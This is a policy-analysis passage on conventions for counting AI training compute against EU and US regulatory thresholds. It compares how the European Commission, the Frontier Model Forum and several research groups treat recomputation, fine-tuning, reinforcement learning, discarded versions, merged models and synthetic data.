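| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
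| With attention, necessary comparisons only | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| With attention, all comparisons | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours at 400 trillion operations per second | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| The same, with 90% of the time useful | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours at 50% utilisation, as in the Commission's examples | 5.5 × 10^25 |

The choice of method has no legal effect for this model, because every estimate lies between the EU threshold of 10^25 and the US threshold of 10^26. But for a model with a quarter of its compute, the simple formula would give 9.5 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, and including attention would give 1.02 × 10^25, above it.

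### Recomputation

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. A developer can instead discard them and recalculate them during the backward pass. If the computer repeats the whole forward pass, each parameter takes two more operations per token, which brings the total to eight, as *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) calculates. The repeated calculation produces the same numbers, so it doesn't change the finished model.

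Full recomputation adds a third to the work, but developers can often avoid most of it. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a selective method that adds about S / (6 × d), where S is the context length in tokens and d is the model's width. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, with a context of 8,192 tokens, that is 8%. Meta managed memory well enough to train at that context length without recomputation.

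The Frontier Model Forum leaves recomputation out because it saves memory without making the model more capable. The European Commission lists it among the things developers "need not" include. That wording seems to let developers include it, so two companies could both follow the guidelines and report totals a third apart for identical models.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count all the compute they use, including operations that are unnecessary in theory, such as multiplication by zero. They object to leaving these out because every exclusion gives developers a way to make a project look smaller.

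Leaving recomputation out seems right for a threshold that stands in for capability. Suppose two developers train the same model on the same data, and the simple formula gives 8 × 10^24 operations. One has chips with less memory and recomputes everything, so its machines perform about 1.07 × 10^25. Counting the extra operations would put its model above the EU threshold and leave the other developer's identical model below it. The objection from Casper and colleagues is stronger when the count comes from chip time, because the developer then has to say how much of that time went on recomputation, which outsiders may find hard to check.

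The result of a hardware-based estimate depends on which utilisation figure is used. Model FLOPs utilisation counts only the operations the model needs, while hardware FLOPs utilisation counts all the operations the chips perform, including recomputation. With full recomputation and a short context, a run with 30% model utilisation has about 40% hardware utilisation. For 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 16-bit precision, the model figure gives 7.7 × 10^24 operations and the hardware figure gives 1.03 × 10^25.

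The Commission's formula uses average "GPU utilisation" without specifying whether this is model FLOPs utilisation, which excludes recomputation, or hardware FLOPs utilisation, which includes it. Chip-monitoring software often uses the same term for the share of time a chip was busy at all, which can be close to 100%. A shared convention should name the measure that matches its rule on counting recomputation.

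### Averaging the two estimates

Erben and colleagues used data from the research group Epoch AI to compare the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. This spread suggests a few models had gaps well above a factor of two.

The R-squared value, which measures how closely one set of estimates tracks the other, was 0.897. This high value mainly shows that models with a large count by one method also have a large count by the other. It is weak evidence that the two estimates for a particular model fall on the same side of a threshold.

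Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators combine them into one figure. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two estimates. The annex uses the harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The study doesn't explain the difference. The harmonic mean is lower unless the two estimates are equal.

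| Example | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.79 × 10^25 | 4.44 × 10^25 | 4.10 × 10^25 | 4.09 × 10^25 |
| Invented model, gap of 1.4 | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.12 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| Invented model, gap of 2 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 1.44 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^24 |

The choice between the harmonic and geometric means hardly matters for most models, but it can move a model across the EU threshold when the two estimates differ by a factor of two. The harmonic mean is also easier to manipulate because it is always less than twice the lower estimate, whereas the geometric mean has no such limit. A developer who understates one estimate can therefore keep the result low, however large the other estimate is.

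A more basic problem is that averaging helps only when the errors are random. If the hardware-based estimate is higher because it includes recomputation or failed experiments, the two numbers measure different things, and their average follows no convention. If the hardware-based estimate uses a utilisation figure calculated from the model, the average combines two versions of the same estimate. It makes more sense to report one number, state the method used, and keep the other number as a check.

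Published advice differs on which method should come first. The Frontier Model Forum calls the architecture-based formula more precise and often preferable, and treats chip time as a quick way to find models that need closer attention. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend chip time to regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. The Commission lets developers choose. For a standard language model, the architecture-based formula seems the better basis for a shared count, since it doesn't depend on how efficiently the developer used its chips.

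### How much error each convention allows

The Frontier Model Forum's 5% limit on approximations would rule out the simple formula for Llama 3.1 405B. Ignoring attention, as the formula does, lowers the total by more than 6%, yet Erben and colleagues use this model to show that the formula works well.

The European Commission's 30% margin covers the whole estimate, including uncertain utilisation and training plans that may change. The developer must judge the estimate accurate to within that margin and document its assumptions. But the average gap between the two methods is wider than the margin. If two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 and the developer reports the lower one when the higher is correct, the error is 40% of the reported figure.

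The 20% figure from Erben and colleagues has a different purpose. It lets developers leave activities out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks about a particular activity. Erben and colleagues based the figure on the 23-model comparison. When two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, their geometric mean is about 18% above the lower one, which they rounded up to 20%. But leaving out an activity always lowers the count, whereas an uncertain measurement can be too high or too low.

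The table shows how much compute a developer could have used if it reports just under 10^25 operations and uses the full tolerance.

| Source | What the tolerance covers | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 5% | Simplifications in the calculation | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| European Commission, 30% | The whole estimate | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues, 20% | Activities without detailed tracking | 1.25 × 10^25 |

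A convention that combined the 30% margin with the 20% exemption would allow a total of about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues argue that even a doubling would be tolerable, because compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. This is true for a model at 3 × 10^24, which would stay below 10^25 if its count doubled, but not for a model at 9 × 10^24, which would exceed it.

Casper and colleagues also accept reasonable estimates, and suggest that regulators publish the error margins they will tolerate. A shared convention could go further and apply the threshold to the top of the developer's stated range. A developer who reports 8.5 × 10^24 operations would then be above the EU threshold with a 30% margin but below it with a 10% margin. This would give developers near the threshold a reason to measure more carefully.

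### Which inputs are secret

The architecture-based method is more precise but requires more sensitive information. An outsider needs the number of active parameters and training tokens to use the formula. A more detailed calculation also requires the number of layers, their width and the context lengths used at each stage of training. Erben and colleagues expect developers to treat these details as trade secrets. Publishing only the total compute gives some protection, but anyone who later learns the number of parameters can work out roughly how much data the developer used.

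Chip time reveals less about the model. Outsiders can already estimate from public information how many chips a company has. Utilisation may also be confidential, but Erben and colleagues consider it less sensitive than the model's design. They suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so the individual logs would be very hard to use.

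## The boundary of a model: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and discarded versions

Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs small experiments, pre-trains a base model, trains several versions of it and drops most of them. After release, the developer updates the model, and other companies may download it and train it further. Anyone with the right records can estimate the compute for each of these activities, but a convention has to specify which activities count towards the model's training compute.

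### Where the count begins and ends

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run. Anything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle, so giving an update a new name does not restart the count. The AI Act mentions only activities before deployment when it describes cumulative training compute, but the Commission wants developers below the threshold to monitor the total throughout the lifecycle, which suggests that training after release can push a model over the threshold.

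This broad idea of a model is hard to apply when a developer makes several versions from one base. Suppose the base takes 9 × 10^24 operations, and the developer then trains separate versions for coding, medicine and law with 5 × 10^23 each. Each version has a total of 9.5 × 10^24, below the EU threshold of 10^25, but the whole family has used 1.05 × 10^25. The Commission regards the three versions as one model, yet its general rule counts only compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the medical training contributed nothing to the coding version. The guidelines do not settle which total applies.

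The Frontier Model Forum considers each version separately. If several versions exceed a threshold, it wants developers to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing them all would be very expensive. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may prefer to regulate model families or developers, but leave the details open.

The Commission's narrower definition of training compute, which covers only direct contributions to parameter updates, applies to ordinary general-purpose models. The cumulative total applies to models with systemic risk and to deciding whether a model is in that category. One model can therefore have two correct totals, and a developer whose model might come near 10^25 has to calculate the cumulative total first to learn which definition applies.

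### When another company modifies the model

In the Commission's view, a company that further trains someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, and so takes on legal duties, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold for modifying it is 1.27 × 10^25 operations, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens.

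The European Commission set the limit as a proportion of the base model's training compute because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. Under a fixed limit, a company could train a small model on far more new data than a large one before acquiring any duties. The Commission says it set the limit high so that most fine-tuning would stay exempt. A company that exceeds it usually has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the base model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company takes on all the duties for such models.

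Companies that don't know the original count and can't estimate it use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the base model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. This fallback is nearly four times stricter than the real limit for the 3.8 × 10^25 model, and 80 times stricter for a base model of 8 × 10^24. Companies that build on a model therefore face a stricter limit when its developer keeps the training compute secret.

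The one-third rule works less well when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose each adds 33% more training compute, just under the limit. The guidelines refer to the "original model" but don't specify whether the second company should compare its compute with that of the base model or of the first company's version.

| Training so far | Each company adds 33% of the previous version | Each company adds 33% of the base |
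|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| After company 1 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| After company 2 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| After company 3 | 8.9 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| After company 4 | 1.19 × 10^26 | 8.8 × 10^25 |

None of the four companies exceeds the limit, but the final model has had two to three times as much training as the base. The Commission justifies the limit partly by arguing that the original developer cannot foresee how a modification above the limit will change the risks, but the same is true of several smaller modifications that add up to as much. The Commission has some room to respond, because the one-third figure is only an indicator, and a company that acts on the original developer's behalf does not count as a separate modifier.

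There is a second gap below the threshold. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24, or 31% of the original amount. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 operations would have triggered the systemic-risk duties if one developer had done all the training. But the first company's model is below the threshold, and the second company's addition is too small to make it a provider under the one-third rule. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk, but neither company would have to notify the Commission.

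Counting all training toward one total, regardless of who did it, would close both gaps. It would also put every hobbyist's version of Llama 3.1 405B above the EU threshold, because the base model alone exceeds it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified Llama models at the end of 2024. They propose adding fine-tuning compute to the original total only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one step or several. All four companies in the table would exceed that limit.

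The 15% figure comes from a scaling law for pre-training. A model's loss varies by about 1% at random, so the calculation uses a 2% improvement as the smallest one that a tester could reliably detect. Under the scaling law, a 2% improvement takes about 14.4% more compute, which was rounded up to 15%. The calculation assumes that fine-tuning improves a model about as much as extra pre-training would. Reinforcement learning can improve a model much more than that, so 15% may be too high.

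California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it would have covered anyone who spent over $10 million fine-tuning a model already above 10^26 operations with at least 3 × 10^25 more. That threshold is about 30% of the compute of a base model just above 10^26, close to the EU's third, but only 3% for a base model ten times larger.

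Casper and colleagues propose instead that a developer who downloads another developer's open model for free should count only the compute it adds itself. They reason that records of how open models were made are often poor, and that anyone can already use those models' capabilities. Company 1 in the table would then report about 1.3 × 10^25 instead of 5.1 × 10^25. To stop developers from openly releasing a half-finished model and then restarting the count when they continue training it, they suggest that developers still count the compute behind their own recent releases, for example those from the previous six months.

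Part of the difficulty is that the same number is used to measure a model's training compute and to decide which companies have duties. A shared convention could define a model's count as the sum of all the training that went into its parameters, and each government could decide separately how much a company must add before it acquires duties. Two countries would then agree on a model's count even if they set different rules for companies that modify it.

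### What reinforcement learning costs

Ordinary fine-tuning is easy to count, because the model trains on existing examples and the usual formula applies. In reinforcement learning, each step has its own cost:

- Generating the answers, called rollouts, takes about two operations per parameter for each token.
- Scoring computer code by running a test takes almost no compute by comparison, but a reward model, which is a model trained to judge answers, needs its own forward pass over every answer.
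- Updating the model on the scored answers takes the usual six operations per parameter and token.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of answers. A reward model of the same size scores all the answers, and the developer discards half of them before the update. The table shows how much compute each step uses and how three of the conventions seem to treat it.

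| Step | Operations | European Commission, cumulative total | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 2 × 10^23 | Counts, including discarded answers | Counts for answers used in training | Counts |
| Running the reward model | 2 × 10^23 | Probably counts | Counts | Counts |
| Updating the model | 3 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training the reward model beforehand | Varies | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |

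The updates account for 3 × 10^23 of the 7 × 10^23 operations in the first three rows. If a developer pre-trained a model with 7 × 10^24 operations and spent another 5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, split in the same proportions, counting only the updates from reinforcement learning would give a total of 9.1 × 10^24. Counting all three steps would give 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

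The Commission's guidelines include the forward passes used to generate non-public training data, even for samples the developer discards. Rollouts fit that description, although the guidelines do not mention them by name. Under the narrower definition for ordinary models, a developer could argue that generating an answer contributes only indirectly to a parameter update. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, published in May 2024 before reasoning models became common, has no rule for rollouts or reward models.

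Erben and colleagues have the clearest test. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. A rollout meets the second condition because the developer generates it from the current model, and it would be much less useful for training a different one.

The main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move, while training on the result took only about 10^11. Counting only the training updates would have left out more than 99% of the compute. The imbalance is much smaller in the language model example, but it grows when a developer generates many answers and trains on only a few.

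Reward models are harder to classify. The Commission excludes the compute for training "auxiliary" models, including reward models and value functions, but does not address running them. Since its general rule includes all compute that contributes to capabilities, running them probably counts. Erben and colleagues count running a fixed reward model but not training it, except that they count both models when two train together and each depends on the other. A value function, which predicts how well an unfinished answer will score, often trains alongside the main model, so this exception seems to cover it. If the value function were as large as the main model in the example and trained on the same tokens, training it would add another 3 × 10^23 operations that the Commission leaves out.

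Excluding the training of reward models could come to omit a significant amount of compute. In a 2025 essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI noted that building a reward model can involve generating millions of answers. OpenAI researchers gave reward models and a "universal verifier" much of the credit for their system's gold-medal result at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But a developer can use one reward model for many other models, and no convention explains how to divide its training compute among them. A convention would avoid that problem if it counted the compute used to run the reward model and listed the compute used to train it separately.

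### How large post-training has become

Post-training can be a tiny part of a model's total training compute. Erben and colleagues put supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of pre-training, which they call an educated guess. The Allen Institute for AI further trained a version of that model, Tülu 3 405B, on pairs of better and worse answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the original training, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

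Reinforcement learning for reasoning is on a different scale. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training took about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's budget, which is at the limit of their exemption from detailed tracking. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a related DeepSeek model, took a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

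The reinforcement learning used to train OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, the model Epoch AI believes o1 was built from. With that training and more time to work on each answer, the score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI argues that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. An operation in reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model far more than one in pre-training, but every convention counts the two equally.

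Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. One more tenfold increase would take reinforcement learning from a fifth of pre-training compute to twice as much. That pace could not last for long, but a rule that ignores rollouts could quickly become outdated.

Firm figures are scarce because few companies publish how they split compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, among the developers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. Shares of money or chip time are poor substitutes for shares of operations, because reinforcement learning involves generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. If a developer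 uses a third of its chip time for reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest for pre-training at 30%, reinforcement learning accounts for only 14% of the operations.

The conventions also differ on fine-tuning for safety. Casper and colleagues would exempt training that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, because they do not want the count to discourage it. Erben and colleagues advise against such an exemption because safety and capability are often hard to separate and the same training can improve both. When safety training uses as little compute as in the Tülu example, an exemption would hardly change the total, so counting it seems simpler. The Commission does exempt evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing), provided they are purely diagnostic.

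### Discarded versions and failed experiments

AI companies spend most of their research computing money on work outside the final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares total research computing spending with the estimated cost of training the released models, including post-training. The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai became available when they went public in January 2026.

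| Company | Research computing budget | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These shares measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the gap in operations is probably smaller. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of the estimated training cost comes from a single video model. Still, if OpenAI's other work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, counting everything would make its total almost six times that of the final runs alone.

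The Frontier Model Forum, the European Commission and Erben and colleagues all exclude compute used for discarded versions of a model. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the final model does not explicitly include information from those versions. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as research that leads to a more efficient training method. Erben and colleagues compare failed experiments to earlier published research, which also helps a developer but which nobody counts.

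Casper and colleagues want to count the compute spent on discarded versions. Developers often train, test and retrain until a model meets their requirements, or train several versions and pick the best. The rejected versions influence the result because they inform the developer's choice. Casper and colleagues also expect developers to exploit any exclusion, including one for discarded versions. They accept that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research that later proves useful for a particular model, and would require developers to explain their choices in an itemised report that auditors can check.

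The argument for counting discarded versions is strongest when those versions are full-sized. A developer could train five versions with 8 × 10^24 operations each, release the best one and report 8 × 10^24, although the project used 4 × 10^25. But picking the best of five similar models usually improves performance much less than training one model five times as long, so reporting 4 × 10^25 would exaggerate what the model can do.

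Counting the compute used in experiments would also give identical models different totals. A company that learns from a rival's publications can skip many of the experiments the rival had to run. If both end up with the same model, the rival's total could be several times higher, even though the models pose the same risks. One experiment may also inform a dozen later models, and any way of dividing its compute among them would be arbitrary.

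For a threshold meant to identify capable models, excluding discarded versions seems right. Including them makes more sense when states want to compare their whole AI programmes, or when an inspector can see how long chips ran but not what they were doing. In the second case, a government could attribute a large run to failed experiments, and the inspector would have little chance of disproving it. Reporting discarded work separately would serve both purposes. A discarded version should also be counted if the developer later uses its parameters or outputs in a model it releases.

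### Merged and assembled models

Developers can merge models by averaging their parameters. In the simplest case, they average copies saved at different points in one training run. Each copy includes the training that produced the earlier ones, so Erben and colleagues count the run's compute once.

When a developer merges separately trained versions of a model, Erben and colleagues count the training of the shared base once and add the training unique to each copy. If a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations, makes three copies, trains each on different data with another 1.5 × 10^24 operations, and averages the results, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 operations.

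| Method | Total |
|---|---|
| Largest single version | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| Shared base once, plus each version's own training | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Sum of the three versions' full totals | 2.25 × 10^25 |

The last method counts the base model's training compute three times, although the base was trained only once. The European Commission includes the compute used to train the merged parameters but does not mention shared bases. The natural reading is that each operation counts once, which would put this model just above the EU threshold.

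The Frontier Model Forum adds up the compute of separately trained models if the developer combines them and then trains the combined model further. It treats models as separate if they only work side by side, as when a filter checks a chatbot's answers. A merged model without further training fits neither description. Erben and colleagues likewise do not add up the compute of models that remain separate, even if software sends each question to the model best able to answer it.

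Erben and colleagues recommend an exception for models assembled from existing parts: counting only the largest component's compute, because combining models does not necessarily create new capabilities. If a developer trained ten models with 10^25 operations each and used them as the starting blocks of one mixture-of-experts model, the count would be 10^25 rather than the sum, 10^26. They admit that developers could hide compute this way, and suggest changing the rule if that happens. For example, with ten components of 9 × 10^24 operations each, the largest would be below the EU threshold, although the sum would be 9 × 10^25.

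The sum seems the safer rule here. It may overstate the capabilities of an assembled model, but the EU lets developers argue that a model above the threshold is an exception. A regulator might never notice a count that is too low. The Commission already includes the compute used to produce existing parameters that a developer builds into a model, for instance as a starting point.

That rule, however, fits poorly with the one-third rule. A company that uses 10^25 operations to continue training someone else's model, itself trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, could describe the work as a modification, which would be below the one-third limit. If it instead used the same parameters to start a new model of its own, the total would be 4.8 × 10^25 and it would have to notify the Commission. The computation could be identical in both cases, and the guidelines do not explain how to tell them apart.

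## Synthetic data

Human-written text takes compute only when a model trains on it, but synthetic data also takes compute to generate. Erben and colleagues separate three uses of compute for synthetic data: training the model that generates the data, running that model to produce the data, and training the new model on the result.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens and then uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens of text. The developer keeps the best tenth and trains a second model, with 100 billion parameters, on that trillion tokens and 12 trillion tokens of human-written text.

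| Activity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the generating model | 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Generating the data | 2 × 200 billion × 10 trillion | 4 × 10^24 |
| Training the new model on the synthetic data | 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 |
| Training the new model on human-written text | 6 × 100 billion × 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 |

The new model's own training totals 7.8 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold of 10^25. Counting the compute used to generate the data raises the total to 1.18 × 10^25, above the threshold. Counting the generating model's training as well would raise it to about 3 × 10^25, but whether to include that training is the same question as whether to include a teacher model's training in distillation.

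Generating data can easily take more compute than training on it. If the generating model has G active parameters, the new model has N, and the developer keeps a share k of what it generates, then:

Generation compute / compute for training on the data once = G / (3 × N × k)

When the model that generates the data is the same size as the model trained on it, generation takes a third as much compute as training if the developer keeps every sample, and more than three times as much if it keeps one in ten. Generation's share of the compute falls if the developer trains on the data several times.

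### The EU rule

The articles of the AI Act set a threshold for the cumulative computation used in training, but they don't list what counts toward it. *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, which the AI Act Service Desk publishes online, gives synthetic data generation as an example, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning.

The AI Office (2025), the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, turned this into a draft rule in April 2025. The draft included synthetic data generation because it contributes directly to training. The Commission's final guidelines that July added that the forward passes used to generate the data count even for samples the developer discards, and that publicly accessible data is exempt. Both details apply only to the cumulative total.

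The Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer could not have selected the 10 without generating the rest. In the example above, counting only the tokens the developer kept would reduce the generation compute from 4 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^23. The model's total would then be 8.2 × 10^24, below the threshold.

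Developers also have to select the best samples. If they grade all 10 trillion tokens with another model that has 200 billion active parameters, this takes a further 4 × 10^24 operations. The Commission's rule on synthetic data mentions only the passes that generate it, but its general rule, to include all compute that contributes to capabilities, seems to cover grading too. Erben and colleagues exclude data preprocessing.

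The Commission also exempts failed experiments in generating synthetic data if the developer discards the results. This is hard to reconcile with its rule that rejected samples count. If the developer generates its 10 trillion tokens in ten equal batches, each with different instructions to the model, and keeps only the best batch, the other nine could be either rejected samples or failed experiments. The total is 1.18 × 10^25 if they count and 8.2 × 10^24 if they don't, and the guidelines contain no test for deciding which applies. A workable test might be whether the developer used the discarded batches to select the one it kept.

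Another unclear case is when a developer trains a new model on answers that an earlier model gave to paying users. Those answers are synthetic data and usually private, so a literal reading of the guidelines would count the compute used to generate them. The recital suggests excluding that compute, since the recital covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and the developer ran the earlier model to serve its customers. A shared convention could settle this by counting only the compute used for data that a developer generates for the purpose of training.

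### The case for leaving it out

Erben and colleagues recommend counting the compute used to train on synthetic data but not the compute used to produce it, as long as the data is reusable. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the recital. Their main reason is that such data keeps its value outside any one training run. A developer can store it, sell it or use it to train a different model, so producing it is more like compiling a dataset than training a model.

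They also doubt that anyone could check the figures. An auditor would struggle to tell whether a model wrote part of a dataset, let alone which model. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed models whose developers have not disclosed the training compute.

Rejection rates are their third concern. One developer may keep the best of 10 generated answers, while another keeps the best of 100. The second uses ten times as much compute, but the resulting data could look much the same. In the running example, keeping one token in a hundred instead of one in ten would raise the generation compute alone to 4 × 10^25, four times the EU threshold. The new model would probably not be correspondingly more capable.

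Variable rejection rates seem to be the weakest argument for excluding all compute used to generate synthetic data. A developer that generates its own data can log how many tokens the model wrote, so variable rates are a reason to keep records. They are a better argument for counting rejected samples separately from kept ones.

The comparison with human-written data is a bigger problem for the EU rule. A developer could pay mathematicians to write worked solutions or have a model generate equally good ones. The two resulting models might be identical, but only the second model's total would include the compute used to generate the solutions. However, no company could hire enough people to write a trillion tokens, so at large scale a developer that doesn't generate data would usually have to use less data or train longer on what exists.

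Casper and colleagues want developers to count the compute spent on synthetic data. Their general objection to exclusions is fairly strong here, because generation is easy to separate from training. A developer close to a threshold could spend its next 4 × 10^24 operations on generating better data instead of on a larger training run. If generation doesn't count, the reported total stays the same while the model improves.

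The Frontier Model Forum's principles do not mention synthetic data, and a developer could use them to argue for or against counting the compute used to generate it. The principles exclude discarded branches because the final model includes no information from them. That reasoning would favour counting the compute behind synthetic data, because a model does learn from that data. The principles also treat separately trained models as separate, which would favour excluding the generating model's compute.

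For a capability threshold, it seems better to count the compute used to generate synthetic data when the developer produced the data itself. Generating and selecting data changes what the model learns, unlike recomputation, which leaves the finished model unchanged. The difficulty of auditing matters more between rival states, where a government could describe a generated dataset as human-written and an inspector might be unable to prove otherwise. If each government declared generation compute separately, the others could at least compare the remaining figures without relying on that declaration.

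### Bought, published and shared data

The table applies both rules to the same new model and one trillion tokens of data, changing only where the data comes from or what the developer does with it.

| Synthetic data | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The developer generates it and keeps it private | 1.18 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Another company's service generates it | 8.8 × 10^24 to 1.58 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
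| The developer publishes it just before training | 7.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| The developer uses it for five such models | 1.18 × 10^25 each | 7.8 × 10^24 each |

A developer that generates data through another company's paid service knows how many tokens it bought, including those it later rejected, but usually doesn't know how many active parameters the underlying model has. The range in the table is based on an assumed count of 50 billion to 400 billion. A developer that guessed 50 billion would report a total below the EU threshold, while one that guessed 200 billion would report one above it.

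The problem is worse for bought datasets, because the buyer may not know the rejection rate either. The AI Office recognised both problems in its draft and proposed to let developers use reasonable estimates where precise information was impractical to get, provided they documented their method. The final guidelines contain no special provision for bought data, so the general 30% error margin applies. That margin is of little use to a buyer who cannot tell whether the seller kept every sample or one in a hundred.

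The seller could state how many operations each token took, but anyone could then estimate the number of active parameters, which many companies keep secret, by dividing that figure by two. A regulator could instead publish a default number of operations per token for each widely used service. The defaults would be crude, but every buyer would use the same ones.

Erben and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data. They also warn against treating companies that generate data themselves differently from companies that buy it. The Commission's rule should in principle give both the same total, but a buyer has much more freedom to choose a low estimate.

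The exemption for public data makes sense in the situation the Commission describes. A developer that collects trillions of tokens from the web may be unable to distinguish synthetic text from the rest. But the exemption depends on whether the data is public, and the guidelines set no date by which it must have been published. In the third row of the table, the developer puts its dataset online the day before training starts, which lowers the total by 4 × 10^24 operations. The developer knows which data it generated, so the Commission's reason for the exemption does not apply.

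Publishing the data lets competitors train on it, which would deter many companies, but probably not one that already releases its models openly. The gap would close if developers had to count any data they had generated or commissioned, whether or not they published it, much as Casper and colleagues propose for a developer's own recent open models.

When several models share a private dataset, the natural reading of the guidelines is that each model's total includes all the compute used to generate the dataset. For five models, the totals then include 2 × 10^25 operations for generation, although the computers performed only 4 × 10^24. Dividing the generation compute equally would add 8 × 10^23 to each model and bring its total to 8.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. It would also lower the first model's count each time the developer trained another model on the dataset, which would reward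 companies for training more models. Each of the five models learns from the whole dataset, so each count should include all the generation compute. But a government adding up its companies' total compute should include the generation only once.

### Self-play

Erben and colleagues do count data generation that depends on the current state of the model being trained, as with AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe that program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started with random play and used no human games. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations, exploring possible continuations and using its neural network to evaluate the positions it reached. This search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the results of the search and the winner of the game, and the improved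 network guided the search in later games.

Erben and colleagues' figure of 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move works out to about 3.4 × 10^10 per simulation, roughly one forward pass. Training on a move takes about three times that, or 10^11. Search therefore takes more compute than training because it runs many simulations per move, and a developer could change the ratio by changing how long the program searches.

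Silver and colleagues trained two versions, the larger of which played 29 million games in about 40 days. At an assumed 200 moves per game, self-play took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Training the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions took about 6 × 10^20 operations.

The Commission's rule and Erben and colleagues' rule would both count the compute used in AlphaGo Zero's search. The Commission's rule requires only that the forward passes generated private training data. Erben and colleagues argue that the positions would be much less useful for training an entirely different model. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so it would not be a general-purpose model under the AI Act.

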